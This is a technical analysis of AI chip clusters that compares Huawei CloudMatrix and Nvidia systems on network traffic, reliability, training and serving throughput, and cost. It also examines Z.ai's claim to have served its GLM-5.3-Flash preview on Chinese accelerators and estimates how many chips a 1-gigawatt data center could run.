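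The second kind of traffic comes from averaging the adjustments between copies, and it has to cross the scale-out network. One set of adjustments is 1.49 terabytes in BF16. Within a CloudMatrix, each of the 384 chips holds a 384th of the set, or 3.9 gigabytes, and averages it with the chips in the same position in the other 26 systems. If these chips are connected in a ring, each sends 7.5 gigabytes, which takes 0.15 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second. In an NVL72, each chip holds a 72nd of the set, or 20.7 gigabytes, and sends 41 gigabytes. This takes 0.82 seconds at the same link speed, more than five times as long.

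Larger groups therefore reduce the load on the scale-out network, because more chips share the work of sending each copy's adjustments. This lets Huawei's customers use a fairly ordinary scale-out network. Zuo and colleagues argue that for most AI work, the general data center network could even carry the traffic between supernodes, which would make the separate RDMA network unnecessary.

The Nvidia cluster in this example would still be faster overall than the CloudMatrix cluster. A GB200 chip runs at about 2.5 petaFLOPS in BF16, over three times the speed of a 910C, going by the system speeds in Patel and colleagues' comparison. At the same 30 percent utilization, the Nvidia cluster would finish the calculations in about 2 seconds. Even if none of the 0.82 seconds of averaging overlapped with the calculations, its step would take less than half as long as Huawei's. A good network lets Huawei's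 chips work together with little waste, but it can't make up for their lower speed when both clusters have the same number of chips.

CloudMatrix's advantage would be greatest over 910Cs in separate servers. If Z.ai had bought 1,250 separate servers, a model of this size would have had to spread over at least a dozen of them, and most of the expert traffic would have gone over the slow links between them. Engineers can reduce that traffic, for example by restricting which experts a token may use, but they would lose time or some model quality. A buyer planning to train large mixture-of-experts models would therefore have had good reason to choose CloudMatrix.

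### What larger groups cost

The most visible drawback of the CloudMatrix design is the number of optical modules it needs. The 27 CloudMatrix systems would contain about 187,000. The NVL72 cluster uses copper inside the racks and would need optical modules only for the scale-out network, or about 40,000 at four per chip.

In 2022 Nvidia announced an optical design of its own, which would have joined 256 H100s in one scale-up group. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put the system into production because the optical modules and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted the same drawbacks because its chips are weaker and electricity is plentiful in China. Patel and colleagues estimate that a CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as an NVL72 and provides a little under twice as much BF16 computing.

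Huawei's latest product suggests how much power the optics use. The Atlas 960E replaces pluggable modules with optical engines that sit close to the chips, an approach known as near-packaged optics. Huawei (2026) says in a press release that 5,500 of these engines replace 48,000 modules in a 4,096-chip system and save more than 550 kilowatts. (TechNode puts the number of modules at 40,000.) The saving is about 134 watts per chip, more than a fifth of what a 910C draws.

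The best clue to reliability also comes from the press release, in which Huawei claims that the change doubles the time the system runs without a fault. If the optics are the only difference, the old modules must have caused at least half of all faults. That is a large share for parts that do no calculating, but it is plausible because there are so many of them. If each of the 187,000 modules in the CloudMatrix cluster failed once in 100 years on average, the cluster would still lose about five modules a day. It would lose about as many chips if each chip failed once every five years.

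A failed module does not have to stop a training run. A CloudMatrix server has 112 links to the switching racks, so losing one or two reduces its bandwidth by less than 2 percent, provided that the software detects the failure and redirects the traffic. A failed chip is worse because it holds part of a model copy that no other chip in its group holds. In the example, it would stop 384 chips in a CloudMatrix but only 72 in an NVL72, unless the operator kept spares. The 27 CloudMatrix systems have 368 chips more than the required 10,000, enough for 13 spares in each. The 139 NVL72 racks have only eight spares in total, so a careful operator would buy more racks.

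Software can also limit the damage from failures. xDeepServe reports that its serving system at first had to restart a whole cluster after a failure and now recovers individual parts. This is easier in serving, where a lost conversation affects one user, than in training, where a lost model copy affects the whole step.

Large groups do help an operator that runs many jobs keep more of its chips in use. A job that needs, say, ten tightly connected chips cannot use five left over in one group and five in another. In a simulation based on real workloads, Zuo and colleagues found that supernodes of 384 chips kept more than 94 percent of their chips allocated, compared with less than 91 percent for supernodes of 224. The switches cost no more per chip at 384 than at 192, because both sizes use every port.

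### Mixing chips from several vendors

A site with chips from several makers cannot currently combine them in one scale-up group, because Huawei's UnifiedBus, Nvidia's NVLink and the other makers' links are incompatible. Huawei has released its specification, which could eventually change this if rivals were willing to build their chips around it. *Co-Fabric* (2026) proposes a shared bus that would treat processors, graphics chips and specialized accelerators as equals, but it is only a research design.

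The scale-out network is less of an obstacle because RoCE runs on ordinary Ethernet switches, which can carry traffic from any maker's chips. The xDeepServe team already uses RoCE to mix two generations of Huawei hardware. It runs prefill on both 910Bs and 910Cs, but runs decode only on the 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems, to use those systems' faster links.

Training one model on chips from several vendors is harder than training it on chips from one. Each vendor has its own library for exchanging data, such as Huawei's HCCL, and the chips in a ring must all send the same pieces of data in the same order and format. Different vendors' chips also round numbers slightly differently, so engineers have to check that the copies of the model stay identical.

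Mixing chips of different speeds can also waste computing power. Suppose half of a 10,000-chip cluster consists of 910Cs at 0.78 petaFLOPS and the other half of chips with half that speed. If every chip gets the same amount of text, the faster ones sit idle half the time, and the cluster runs at 3.9 exaFLOPS instead of 5.9, as if all its chips were slow. Giving the faster chips twice as much text recovers the lost third, but the software then needs the actual speed of each make of chip on each model. XCore Sigma's compilers and runtimes, which 钛媒体 credits with raising the utilization of mixed chips, would help with part of this but cannot speed up the network.

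The state-owned carrier China Unicom has a mixed fleet of about 23,000 chips from several Chinese vendors at a site in Xining, in western China. Their combined speed is 3,579 petaFLOPS, an average of only 0.16 petaFLOPS per chip, which is a fifth of a 910C's BF16 speed. If the Xining figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, 12 CloudMatrix systems, with 4,608 chips in total, would match the site's combined speed.

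Xining shows that chip count is a poor measure of the computing power of Z.ai's site. "At least 10,000 chips" could mean about 8 exaFLOPS if they are 910Cs, or less than 2 if they resemble the average chip in Xining. The carrier in Xining most likely runs each make of chip as a separate pool, since its customers can rent one pool without combining it with another. Z.ai could do the same for serving, with one make per group of servers.

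### Several clusters in one training job

Whether Z.ai can train one model on several of its clusters depends mainly on whether they are on the same site.

In the example, two CloudMatrix clusters that each process 64 million tokens per step would first average their own adjustments and then exchange the results. Each would have to send the other 1.49 terabytes per step. Doing this in a tenth of the 6.3 seconds the calculations take would require a connection of about 19 terabits per second, or 47 links of 400 gigabits per second. That would be a trivial addition to the network on a single site, which already has more than 10,000 such links, but connecting two cities this way would mean reserving a lot of long-distance fiber. The fiber would also have to work without interruption, because every chip in both clusters stops when the exchange does. Distance would add little delay to this exchange,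 since light covers 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about 5 milliseconds and a step takes several seconds. Even 5 milliseconds would be too long for expert traffic, which has to cross the network twice in every layer.

Developers can also let each cluster train its own copy of the model for many steps and average the copies only occasionally. This needs far less bandwidth, but the copies diverge between averages, and the finished model may be slightly worse.

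According to Notebookcheck, Huawei plans to join 64 of the 8,192-chip systems on one site as the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, for a total of 524,288 chips. They would be connected by either RoCE or a version of UnifiedBus that runs over Ethernet. Huawei scheduled the cluster for the fourth quarter of 2026, but the 8,192-chip supernode it depends on does not yet seem to be in service at full size. In a press release promoting its supernodes, carried by AAP as *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing*, Huawei concedes that larger clusters often have lower utilization and frequent interruptions.

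If Z.ai's clusters are in different places, reinforcement learning is the easiest work to split between them. One cluster can update the weights while the others attempt tasks, as Z.ai's Slime system already allows. After an update, the first cluster sends out the new weights, which are 744 gigabytes in FP8, and the others send back mostly text. A one-minute delay would do little harm. Each of the other clusters could also use a different make of chip.

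## Measured training and serving on Chinese chips

Huawei has trained language models on 6,000 to 8,000 of its own chips at a time, not far below the cluster size that Bloomberg's source described. Its results suggest that about 10,000 Ascend 910Cs could train a model like GLM-5 in seven weeks, compared with three weeks on the same number of Nvidia H800s. The largest demonstration of serving is Z.ai's own. In August 2026 it ran a popular free model entirely on Chinese chips for six days, and it later said it had used more than 100,000 of them.

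### Huawei's Pangu models

*Pangu Ultra* (Yin et al., 2025) describes how Huawei trained a model with 135 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend chips, using 13.2 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning it uses every weight for every token. Utilization was above 50 percent, which is high for any hardware.

One reason was that the engineers reduced idle time. They had cut the model into eight consecutive slices and given each slice to a different group of chips. Batches of text pass through the groups in turn, as on an assembly line, so the last group waits at the start of each step and the first group waits at the end. With 16 batches per step, each group works for 16 time slots and waits for seven, so it is idle 30 percent of the time. Huawei started with about this much idle time. It then gave each group six thinner slices from different parts of the model. Each slot became a sixth as long,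 but the number of idle slots stayed at seven, so the idle share fell to 6.8 percent.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently than dense models because the chips training them exchange much more data. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes training one with 718 billion weights, 39 billion of them active per token. It is nearly the same size as GLM-5. An early version reached 18.9 percent utilization on about 4,000 Ascend chips. The engineers later raised this to 30 percent on about 6,000 chips, which processed 1.46 million tokens per second.

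Two of the changes dealt with the traffic between experts. One split each exchange into two stages, so that data first crosses the slow network between servers and then spreads over the fast links inside each server. The other interleaved batches, so that the chips calculate on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. Later that month, Huawei announced a utilization of 41 percent on a cluster of about 10,000 chips.

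The throughput figure is a better basis for estimating training time than an assumed utilization. At 1.46 million tokens per second, GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens would take 226 days. The 6,000 chips were probably 910Bs, which peak at about 0.3 petaFLOPS in BF16. A cluster of 27 CloudMatrix systems has about 4.5 times their combined peak speed and would need 50 days at the same efficiency. CloudMatrix's faster links could shorten this, though failures would lengthen it.

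### Nvidia runs

Utilization in published Nvidia runs is in the same range.

| Training run | Chips | Active weights | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion | over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 39 billion | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 405 billion | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | 37 billion | about 35% |

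The Llama figures are from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The DeepSeek figure is calculated from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which says training took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. The calculation assumes six operations per active weight per token and uses the H800's BF16 peak.

Pangu Ultra used a larger share of its chips' peak speed than Llama did in this table, but its chips still did less computation per second. Half of a 910B's peak is about 0.15 petaFLOPS, while 40 percent of an H100's is about 0.4. A slower chip is easier to keep busy because each calculation takes longer, which leaves more time for the next data to arrive.

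Developers also count operations differently. By the six-operation rule, Pangu Ultra MoE reached only about 19 percent utilization, so Huawei must have included other work, probably the attention calculations. Comparing tokens per second avoids this problem. DeepSeek's H800s each processed about 1,540 tokens per second and Huawei's chips about 240, on models with nearly the same number of active weights. Roughly half of this sixfold gap comes from the H800's higher BF16 peak. The rest reflects how well each team used its chips, and DeepSeek had the advantage of doing most of its multiplication in FP8, which the 910B's hardware doesn't support.

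### Interruptions, and DeepSeek's R2

Utilization figures normally cover only the time when training is running. On 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware. A 10,000-chip cluster with the same failure rate would stop about five times a day. If each stop lasted half an hour, the cluster would lose a tenth of its time. If the chips failed twice as often and each stop lasted an hour, it would lose 40 percent. A failure log from an Ascend cluster would therefore be better evidence of Z.ai's prospects than another utilization figure.

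The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had given up on training its R2 model with Huawei's Ascend chips because of instability, slow links between chips and software inferior to Nvidia's. The sources said Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei hardware after the success of its R1 model that January. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for serving, which delayed a launch planned for May.

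This report is compatible with the Pangu results. Huawei fitted its model to its chips, simulating different model designs on its hardware before choosing one. DeepSeek's methods, including FP8 training, were tuned for the H800, and it would have had to replace some of them. Z.ai has experience with Ascend but probably trained its language models on Nvidia hardware, so it could run into the same problems as DeepSeek.

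DeepSeek is still pursuing domestic chips. Its V3.1 model, released shortly after the Financial Times story, uses a variant of FP8 that the company said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to place a large order for Ascend 950DTs, which do support FP8. It may expect the new chip to be good enough for training, but the order would also make sense if it only wanted to serve its models.

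Developers have published less about training on other makers' chips than on Huawei's. Baidu's *Qianfan-VL* (2025) reports that in a single training job on more than 5,000 Kunlunxin P800 chips, each chip ran at over 90 percent of its speed in a small cluster. This shows that the network could handle a job of that size, but not how fast the chips were in the small cluster. *SpikingBrain* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that hundreds of MetaX C550s trained stably for several weeks, with 23.4 percent utilization for a small model of 7 billion weights. If Z.ai's first cluster is meant for training, Huawei is still the supplier with the strongest record.

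### Serving on CloudMatrix

The best speed figures for serving on Ascend come from Zuo and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix 384. They compared their results with published figures for Nvidia chips, which they did not test themselves. The table gives tokens per second per chip.

| Hardware | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, in CloudMatrix | 6,688 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's own software | 7,839 | 2,325 |
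| Nvidia H100, SGLang | 7,417 | 2,172 |

The 910C reached about 85 percent of the H800's speed in both stages, although its peak 8-bit speed is 76 percent of the H800's. Under these conditions, Huawei's engineers got a slightly larger share of their chip's peak speed than DeepSeek got of Nvidia's. The prefill figure assumes that tokens spread evenly across the model's experts. In ordinary operation, some experts get more work than others, and the 910C's prefill speed was 5,655 tokens per second.

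Decode throughput also depends on how fast each user's reply must arrive. At 1,943 tokens per second per chip, each user receives about 20 tokens per second. When Zuo and colleagues required about 67 tokens per second for each user, a chip could serve far fewer users at once, and its throughput fell to 538 tokens per second.

So with good software, a 910C can serve a large model about as well as Nvidia hardware from 2022 and 2023. These measurements don't cover the two faster generations Nvidia has released since.

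### The Ox Alpha preview

On August 20, 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many developers' models, and on the coding tool OpenCode, which offered it free for a week with almost no limits. On August 26, Z.ai revealed that the model was its new GLM-5.3-Flash and that Chinese chips had handled every request. The model has 320 billion weights, 18 billion of them active. It accepts images and video and can handle up to a million tokens of context.

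Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that the model handled about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the seven days to August 25, twice as many as the next most popular model. 证券时报's *智谱GLM：AI在十万卡国产集群上自建推理系统 两周推理吞吐大幅提升* reports more than 62 trillion tokens in six days across both platforms.

Some accounts overstated the model's traffic about tenfold. The six-day total works out to about 10 trillion tokens a day. According to Yicai Global, OpenCode said the model's provider had prepared capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验* quotes a comment in which SemiAnalysis treats this capacity as actual traffic.

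Z.ai described the preview as its first attempt to serve heavy traffic from a large cluster of Chinese chips, so it presumably relied on other hardware for much of its cloud business before August. Other Chinese developers are also moving to domestic chips. 界面新闻's *智谱、MiniMax国产模型进展超预期* (2026) reports that MiniMax is adapting two of its models to them and expects to bring a large domestic cluster online soon.

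### Tens of thousands of chips, or 100,000

Z.ai's English launch document, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, puts the scale at "tens of thousands of domestically developed accelerators". The Chinese launch statement, as quoted in 东方财富网's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026), mentions a large cluster but gives no number.

The higher figure appeared in the press the next morning. 龙 attributed "more than 100,000" to Z.ai's technical documentation, and 吕 (2026), in *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量*, wrote that Z.ai had officially confirmed 100,000. Three weeks later, Z.ai gave the number in its own engineering account of the project. In a post reported in 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, described a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese accelerators.

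Both figures could be right. "Tens of thousands" may refer to the chips used for the preview, and "more than 100,000" to the whole fleet, including chips in reserve. The fleet was also growing quickly. Two weeks before the launch, TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that Z.ai had newly activated more than 50,000 domestic chips for serving. For the preview week, a range of 50,000 to a little over 100,000 chips is safer than a single figure.

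### Clues about the chips

Z.ai has not named the chipmakers. 龙 cites the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, which heard that the suppliers may be Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon. All three are among the seven vendors whose chips Z.ai adapted GLM-5 for. Using chips from several makers would also fit the way Z.ai divided the work. According to a news item in 证券时报, Moore Threads announced in June that it had adapted GLM-5.2 to its MTT S5000 and stressed the chip's speed at reading long prompts. Z.ai may therefore use it mainly for prefill.

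One weaker clue to who made the chips is an error that Z.ai found while adapting the model. Z.ai traced it to rounding in TF32, a number format that Nvidia introduced. Huawei has its own counterpart, HF32, so the error may point to a maker whose chips resemble Nvidia's. But the error was in an open-source library that runs on several kinds of hardware, so engineers could also have found it on an Nvidia machine.

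东方财富网 quotes Z.ai as saying that a self-developed, high-bandwidth network connects the chips, but doesn't make clear whether Z.ai or a chipmaker developed it. Tang, however, listed limited bandwidth between chips among the main difficulties. This also suggests that much of the fleet consists of ordinary servers, which suit serving better than training, because CloudMatrix's strength is its fast links.

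### How Z.ai tripled the speed

Z.ai says it tripled the system's performance on the same hardware. 华尔街见闻's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* reports that the gain was 3.2 times and that the work took two weeks, from the model's first run on Chinese accelerators until those chips handled all of its traffic. The baseline was Z.ai's own first version, so the gain mainly shows how much of the chips' speed the early software left unused.

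Z.ai divided the chips into three pools. One turns images and video into a form the model can process, another handles prefill, and the third handles decode. Z.ai can enlarge each pool separately, so a surge of long prompts does not slow replies already under way.

Memory was the biggest constraint, especially with contexts of up to a million tokens. Z.ai stored the weights in 8 bits, which shrinks the model to about 320 gigabytes, and also did the calculations in 8 bits. It compressed the caches to a mixture of INT8, FP8 and BF16. It also split some layers across the chips of a server so that each chip holds only part of them, though this requires more communication between the chips. Another technique, ReplaySSM, recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them.

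The model's design also makes it cheaper to run. Some of its layers use linear attention, which summarizes earlier text in a fixed amount of memory instead of keeping a cache entry for every token. According to *GLM-5.3-Flash*, this and other changes reduce the cache to less than a quarter of GLM-5.3's and the attention calculations to a third. These savings would apply on Nvidia chips too, so they don't narrow the gap between Chinese and Nvidia hardware.

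Some of the lost performance came from simple bugs. Prefill chips have to send their caches to the decode chips, and this should happen while other work continues. In Z.ai's first version, one program held a Python lock that lets only one task proceed at a time, so the transfers had to wait and added more than 30 percent to the running time. After the fix, they added less than 1 percent. One decode kernel calculated the same values four times, and removing the repetition made it run 1.71 times as fast.

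Neither bug has much to do with the chips, and the Python one could have slowed an Nvidia cluster just as much. But Nvidia users can usually start from software where others have already fixed such problems. According to 凤凰网, Tang complained that the software for the Chinese chips was immature and lacked some kernels, and that the documentation often left engineers guessing.

A coding agent running on GLM-5.3 did much of the searching and rewriting, under human review. A full test of the system took hours, too slow for an agent that has to try many ideas. The engineers therefore gave it small, quick tests that show which part is slow or wrong. If this works as well on other chips, it will reduce the work of adapting models to each new make, which is one of the main drawbacks of a mixed fleet.

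### Tokens per chip

Based on the published totals, 62 trillion tokens over six days across 100,000 chips works out to an average of roughly 1,200 tokens per second per chip. With 50,000 chips, the average would be about 2,400.

This is not a benchmark, partly because most of the tokens were input, which takes less time per token than output. BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) reports more than 340 million calls on OpenRouter in a week, so the 23.2 trillion tokens average about 68,000 per call, far more than a normal reply. Coding agents typically resend the whole conversation with every call, and the server can take most of it from the cache instead of processing it again. Cached tokens take very little computation but still count toward the total.

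Average throughput also depends on how much work the chips receive, which may be well below what they can handle. In *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek reported that its service used about 1,800 H800s to process 608 billion input tokens in one day, more than half of them from the cache, and produce 168 billion output tokens. That is nearly 5,000 tokens per second per chip, four times the Ox Alpha average, on a model with twice as many active weights. Z.ai's chips were either much slower or mostly idle. Idle time probably explains most of the gap, because traffic was only a tenth of the announced capacity.

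At the full 100 trillion tokens a day, each of 100,000 chips would have to handle about 11,600 tokens per second. A 910C might manage that, because Zuo and colleagues measured 6,688 tokens per second in prefill, and a model with half as many active weights should run about twice as fast. But decode is slower, so most of the input would have to come from the cache. The preview did not test this limit.

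A controlled test would be more useful than any of these averages. SemiAnalysis' public benchmark of serving speeds, *Inference Dashboard / Model*, covers GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 has about 40 billion active weights to Flash's 18 billion, so an Nvidia chip should process Flash roughly twice as fast. Even after that adjustment, the results would not be comparable with Ox Alpha's average, which comes from six days of public traffic that did not keep the chips fully loaded, as a benchmark does.

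### The cost claim

Z.ai claims that its cost per token is comparable to that of "mainstream NVIDIA GPUs", but doesn't say which ones. In China that could mean the H20, which in 8-bit arithmetic has less than a fifth of the 910C's peak speed. Matching the H20 would be easy in prefill but harder in decode, where its fast memory helps. If Z.ai meant the H800, the CloudMatrix results make the claim plausible.

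Parity with Nvidia's newest chips is much less likely. Alderson guessed that Rubin produces five times as many tokens per watt as the 910C, and notes that electricity is usually 10 to 20 percent of the cost of running a cluster. If the share is 15 percent and everything else costs the same per token, using five times as much power per token raises the total cost by 60 percent. Cheaper chips or electricity could offset some of that. Z.ai hasn't published its power use or what it paid for the chips.

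Its low prices don't show that its costs are low either. 龙 lists them as 0.8 yuan per million input tokens, 0.23 yuan for cached input and 2.8 yuan for output, all halved for the first two weeks. At 1,200 tokens per second, a chip handles 4.3 million tokens an hour. At full price, those tokens would earn between 1 yuan if they were all cached input and 3.5 yuan if they were all new input, or about US$0.15 to US$0.50. An accelerator that costs US$21,000 with its share of a server, about the price of a 910C in a CloudMatrix, depreciates by US$0.48 an hour over five years, not counting electricity. At the preview's level of traffic, Z.ai would have struggled to cover the hardware's cost even if users had paid, but with several times the traffic, the same chips could make a profit at the same prices.

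### What outsiders can check

The traffic figures are the best-supported part of this account, because OpenRouter publishes its own counts. Z.ai has released the model's weights, and vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* explains how to run them on a single server with eight accelerators. Anyone with such a server can measure the model's speed on Nvidia hardware and compare its answers with those from Z.ai's service to see whether the compression made the service's answers worse. The fix for the rounding error is in the open-source library Flash Linear Attention.

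Alderson finds that Z.ai's own service replies noticeably more slowly than Western providers running the same model weights. The difference is hard to interpret because Z.ai's chips may be slower, or Z.ai may be serving more users at once on each chip to save money.

None of these tests can identify the chips. Z.ai is the only source for the claim that all the traffic ran on Chinese hardware and for the number of chips used. The hardware claim is plausible because Z.ai cannot legally buy new Nvidia accelerators, and a false claim would be risky for a listed company whose suppliers and landlords know what hardware it uses. SemiAnalysis's comment adds no support because it only repeats what Z.ai said about efficiency and cost.

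No source connects this fleet to the 1-gigawatt site, and at least some of the capacity may belong to other companies. Another item on 证券时报's site reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company with its own data centers, announced on August 27 that it was providing domestic computing power for GLM-5.3-Flash. SenseTime's whole service handled an average of 2.42 trillion tokens a day in July, so it is unlikely to have carried most of the preview's traffic. Bloomberg had reported that part of the 1-gigawatt site was running three weeks before August 12, the date by which Z.ai had activated 50,000 chips. Those chips could be in the new halls, or just as easily in rented data centers elsewhere.

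## What power and chip supply imply

A gigawatt could run about 530,000 Chinese AI chips, which would provide roughly a third of the computing power of Nvidia B300 chips using the same electricity. Filling the site would take over a third of the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026, and other large buyers want them too. The site will probably be no more than a fifth full at the end of the year.

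### From a gigawatt to a number of chips

The number of chips a site can power is:

chips = site power / (facility overhead × all-in power per chip)

According to SemiAnalysis's all-in power figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, one CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, including network and storage, or 1.46 kilowatts for each of its 384 Ascend 910Cs. With a facility overhead of 1.25, a 1-gigawatt site has 800 megawatts for computing equipment, enough for 549,000 of these chips in about 1,430 systems. By the same figures, an Nvidia NVL72 rack with GB200 chips draws 145 kilowatts, or 2.01 kilowatts per chip, so the site could run 397,000 Nvidia chips.

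A common shortcut gives a higher chip count for Huawei. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's power rating by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, a factor that comes from Nvidia's H100 servers. If a 910C draws 600 watts, its all-in power would be 1.09 kilowatts and the site could run 733,000 chips. That count may be about right for 910Cs in ordinary eight-chip servers, but it is too high for CloudMatrix, which also has to power 18 optical modules per chip and four racks of switches.

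Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists about 112,000 Ascend chips, nearly all of them the newer 910C, and 170 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment) at Huawei's Horinger data center. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which matches the CloudMatrix figure. However, Epoch AI may have calculated the number of chips from the power, in which case the match is not independent confirmation.

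Epoch AI expects Horinger to add 30,000 more 910Cs and 76,000 Ascend 950DTs, and its IT power to rise by 181 megawatts. The 910Cs would need about 45 of those megawatts, which leaves 1.8 kilowatts for each 950DT. That is plausible, since Huawei's product pages give 1.6 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip for whole 950DT systems. The same calculation for Huawei's site in Wuhu gives about 1.24 kilowatts for each 950PR, but this estimate is rougher because the site has more kinds of chips.

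### Computing power per gigawatt

The table converts each chip's power into computing power for a 1-gigawatt site with an overhead of 1.25.

| Chip | All-in power | Chips per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 average | 1.5 kW | 533,000 | 0.59 | 313,000 |
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | 1.46 kW | 549,000 | 0.79 | 434,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.24 kW | 645,000 | 0.5 | 323,000 |
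| Ascend 950DT | 1.8 kW | 444,000 | 0.5 | 222,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.01 kW | 397,000 | 2.53 | 1,004,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.28 kW | 351,000 | 2.53 | 887,000 |

The first row uses the average computing power of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Its 1.5 kilowatts is a round figure, and weighting the three Ascend models by expected output gives 1.42 kilowatts.

The B300's power figure comes from a stock market filing by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the filing lists 220 megawatts for 110,000 B300s in Nvidia's GB300 systems, or 2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for equipment outside the AI servers. The B300 looks less efficient than the GB200 partly because SemiAnalysis's figure for the GB200 seems to include less of this equipment. By Epoch AI's method, a GB200 needs 2.17 kilowatts.

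A gigawatt of B300s therefore has about 2.8 times the computing power of a gigawatt of average 2026 Ascends. The ratio is 2.0 if the Chinese site uses only 910Cs and 4.0 if it uses only 950DTs.

Measured in H100-equivalents, Z.ai would get half as much computing power by filling the site with Huawei's newest chip as it would with the 910C. But H100-equivalents don't account for memory. The site would have a total memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million terabytes per second with either chip, so the two would be much closer in decode performance.

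Nvidia's advantage per gigawatt also depends on the measure. The B300 site would have 1.6 times the memory bandwidth of either Ascend site, but about 5.3 times the FP4 speed of the 950DT site. Bandwidth matters more for decode, and FP4 speed matters more for prefill with 4-bit models. These ratios exclude utilization, which varies at least as much between engineering teams as between makes of chip.

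### How far the inputs could shift the result

Facility overhead is the easiest input to get wrong. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence about a site. These are peak values, which a builder has to plan for because they cover cooling on the hottest days. Average values are usually a little lower. Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, assumes an average of 1.3 for sites that run generative AI, compared with about 1.6 for data centers worldwide.

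Across the three Ascend models and overheads of 1.2 to 1.4, a gigawatt runs 400,000 to 670,000 chips and provides 200,000 to 450,000 H100-equivalents. Raising the overhead equally at both sites does not change the ratio between Nvidia and Ascend chips, because it reduces both results by the same proportion. If the Chinese site had an overhead of 1.4 and the Nvidia site 1.2, the central ratio would rise from 2.8 to 3.3.

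It is also unclear whether "1 gigawatt" covers the whole site or only its computing equipment. 中财网 compares the data center's power use at full load with that of 750,000 homes, which suggests the figure covers the whole site. If it covered only the computing equipment, the site could hold 667,000 average Ascend chips instead of 533,000.

All of these results fit the "hundreds of thousands" of chips that All About Industries said Z.ai would need, although they are in the upper part of that range. A site with 200,000 chips would use the full gigawatt only if each chip needed 4 kilowatts, more than twice the power per chip of any of the Ascend systems.

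### One 10,000-chip cluster

A cluster of 27 CloudMatrix systems has 10,368 chips and draws 15.1 megawatts, or 18.9 megawatts with facility overhead. That is less than 2 percent of the site's power, so the site could power about 53 such clusters.

| | 27 CloudMatrix 384 systems | 139 NVL72 racks with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,368 | 10,008 |
| Power, with facility overhead | 19 MW | 29 MW |
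| H100-equivalents | 8,200 | 25,300 |

The Nvidia cluster draws 50 percent more power and has three times the computing power. To match it, Z.ai would need about 84 CloudMatrix systems with 32,000 chips in total, which would draw 59 megawatts. It would also have to connect three times as many chips for a single training job.

The extra electricity matters less in China than it would in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's article on CloudMatrix, electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, electricity for a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $490 million a year at full load. Epoch AI's *Data centers* reports that large AI sites typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, which would reduce the bill to between $290 million and $390 million.

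The hardware costs far more. At the $8.2 million per CloudMatrix given in Lockwood's notes, filling the site would cost nearly $12 billion, or about $2.3 billion a year over five years. By Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and network for an Nvidia site with the same power would cost about $21 billion. Per H100-equivalent, CloudMatrix costs roughly $27,000 and Nvidia $23,000, a much smaller gap than in power per H100-equivalent.

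### Two Nvidia sites of similar size

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is the closest documented match to a full 1-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site's eight buildings, all running since about November 1, 2026, have 824 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 1,019,000 H100s. That works out to about 400,000 chips, three quarters of them B300s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts the whole site's power at 1.2 gigawatts.

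Scaled down to 1 gigawatt, Abilene would have about 340,000 chips and 870,000 H100-equivalents, very close to the B300 row of the table. The match is partly luck, because Abilene's facility overhead of about 1.43 is higher than the table assumes, but its chips draw less power than the table's 2.28 kilowatts.

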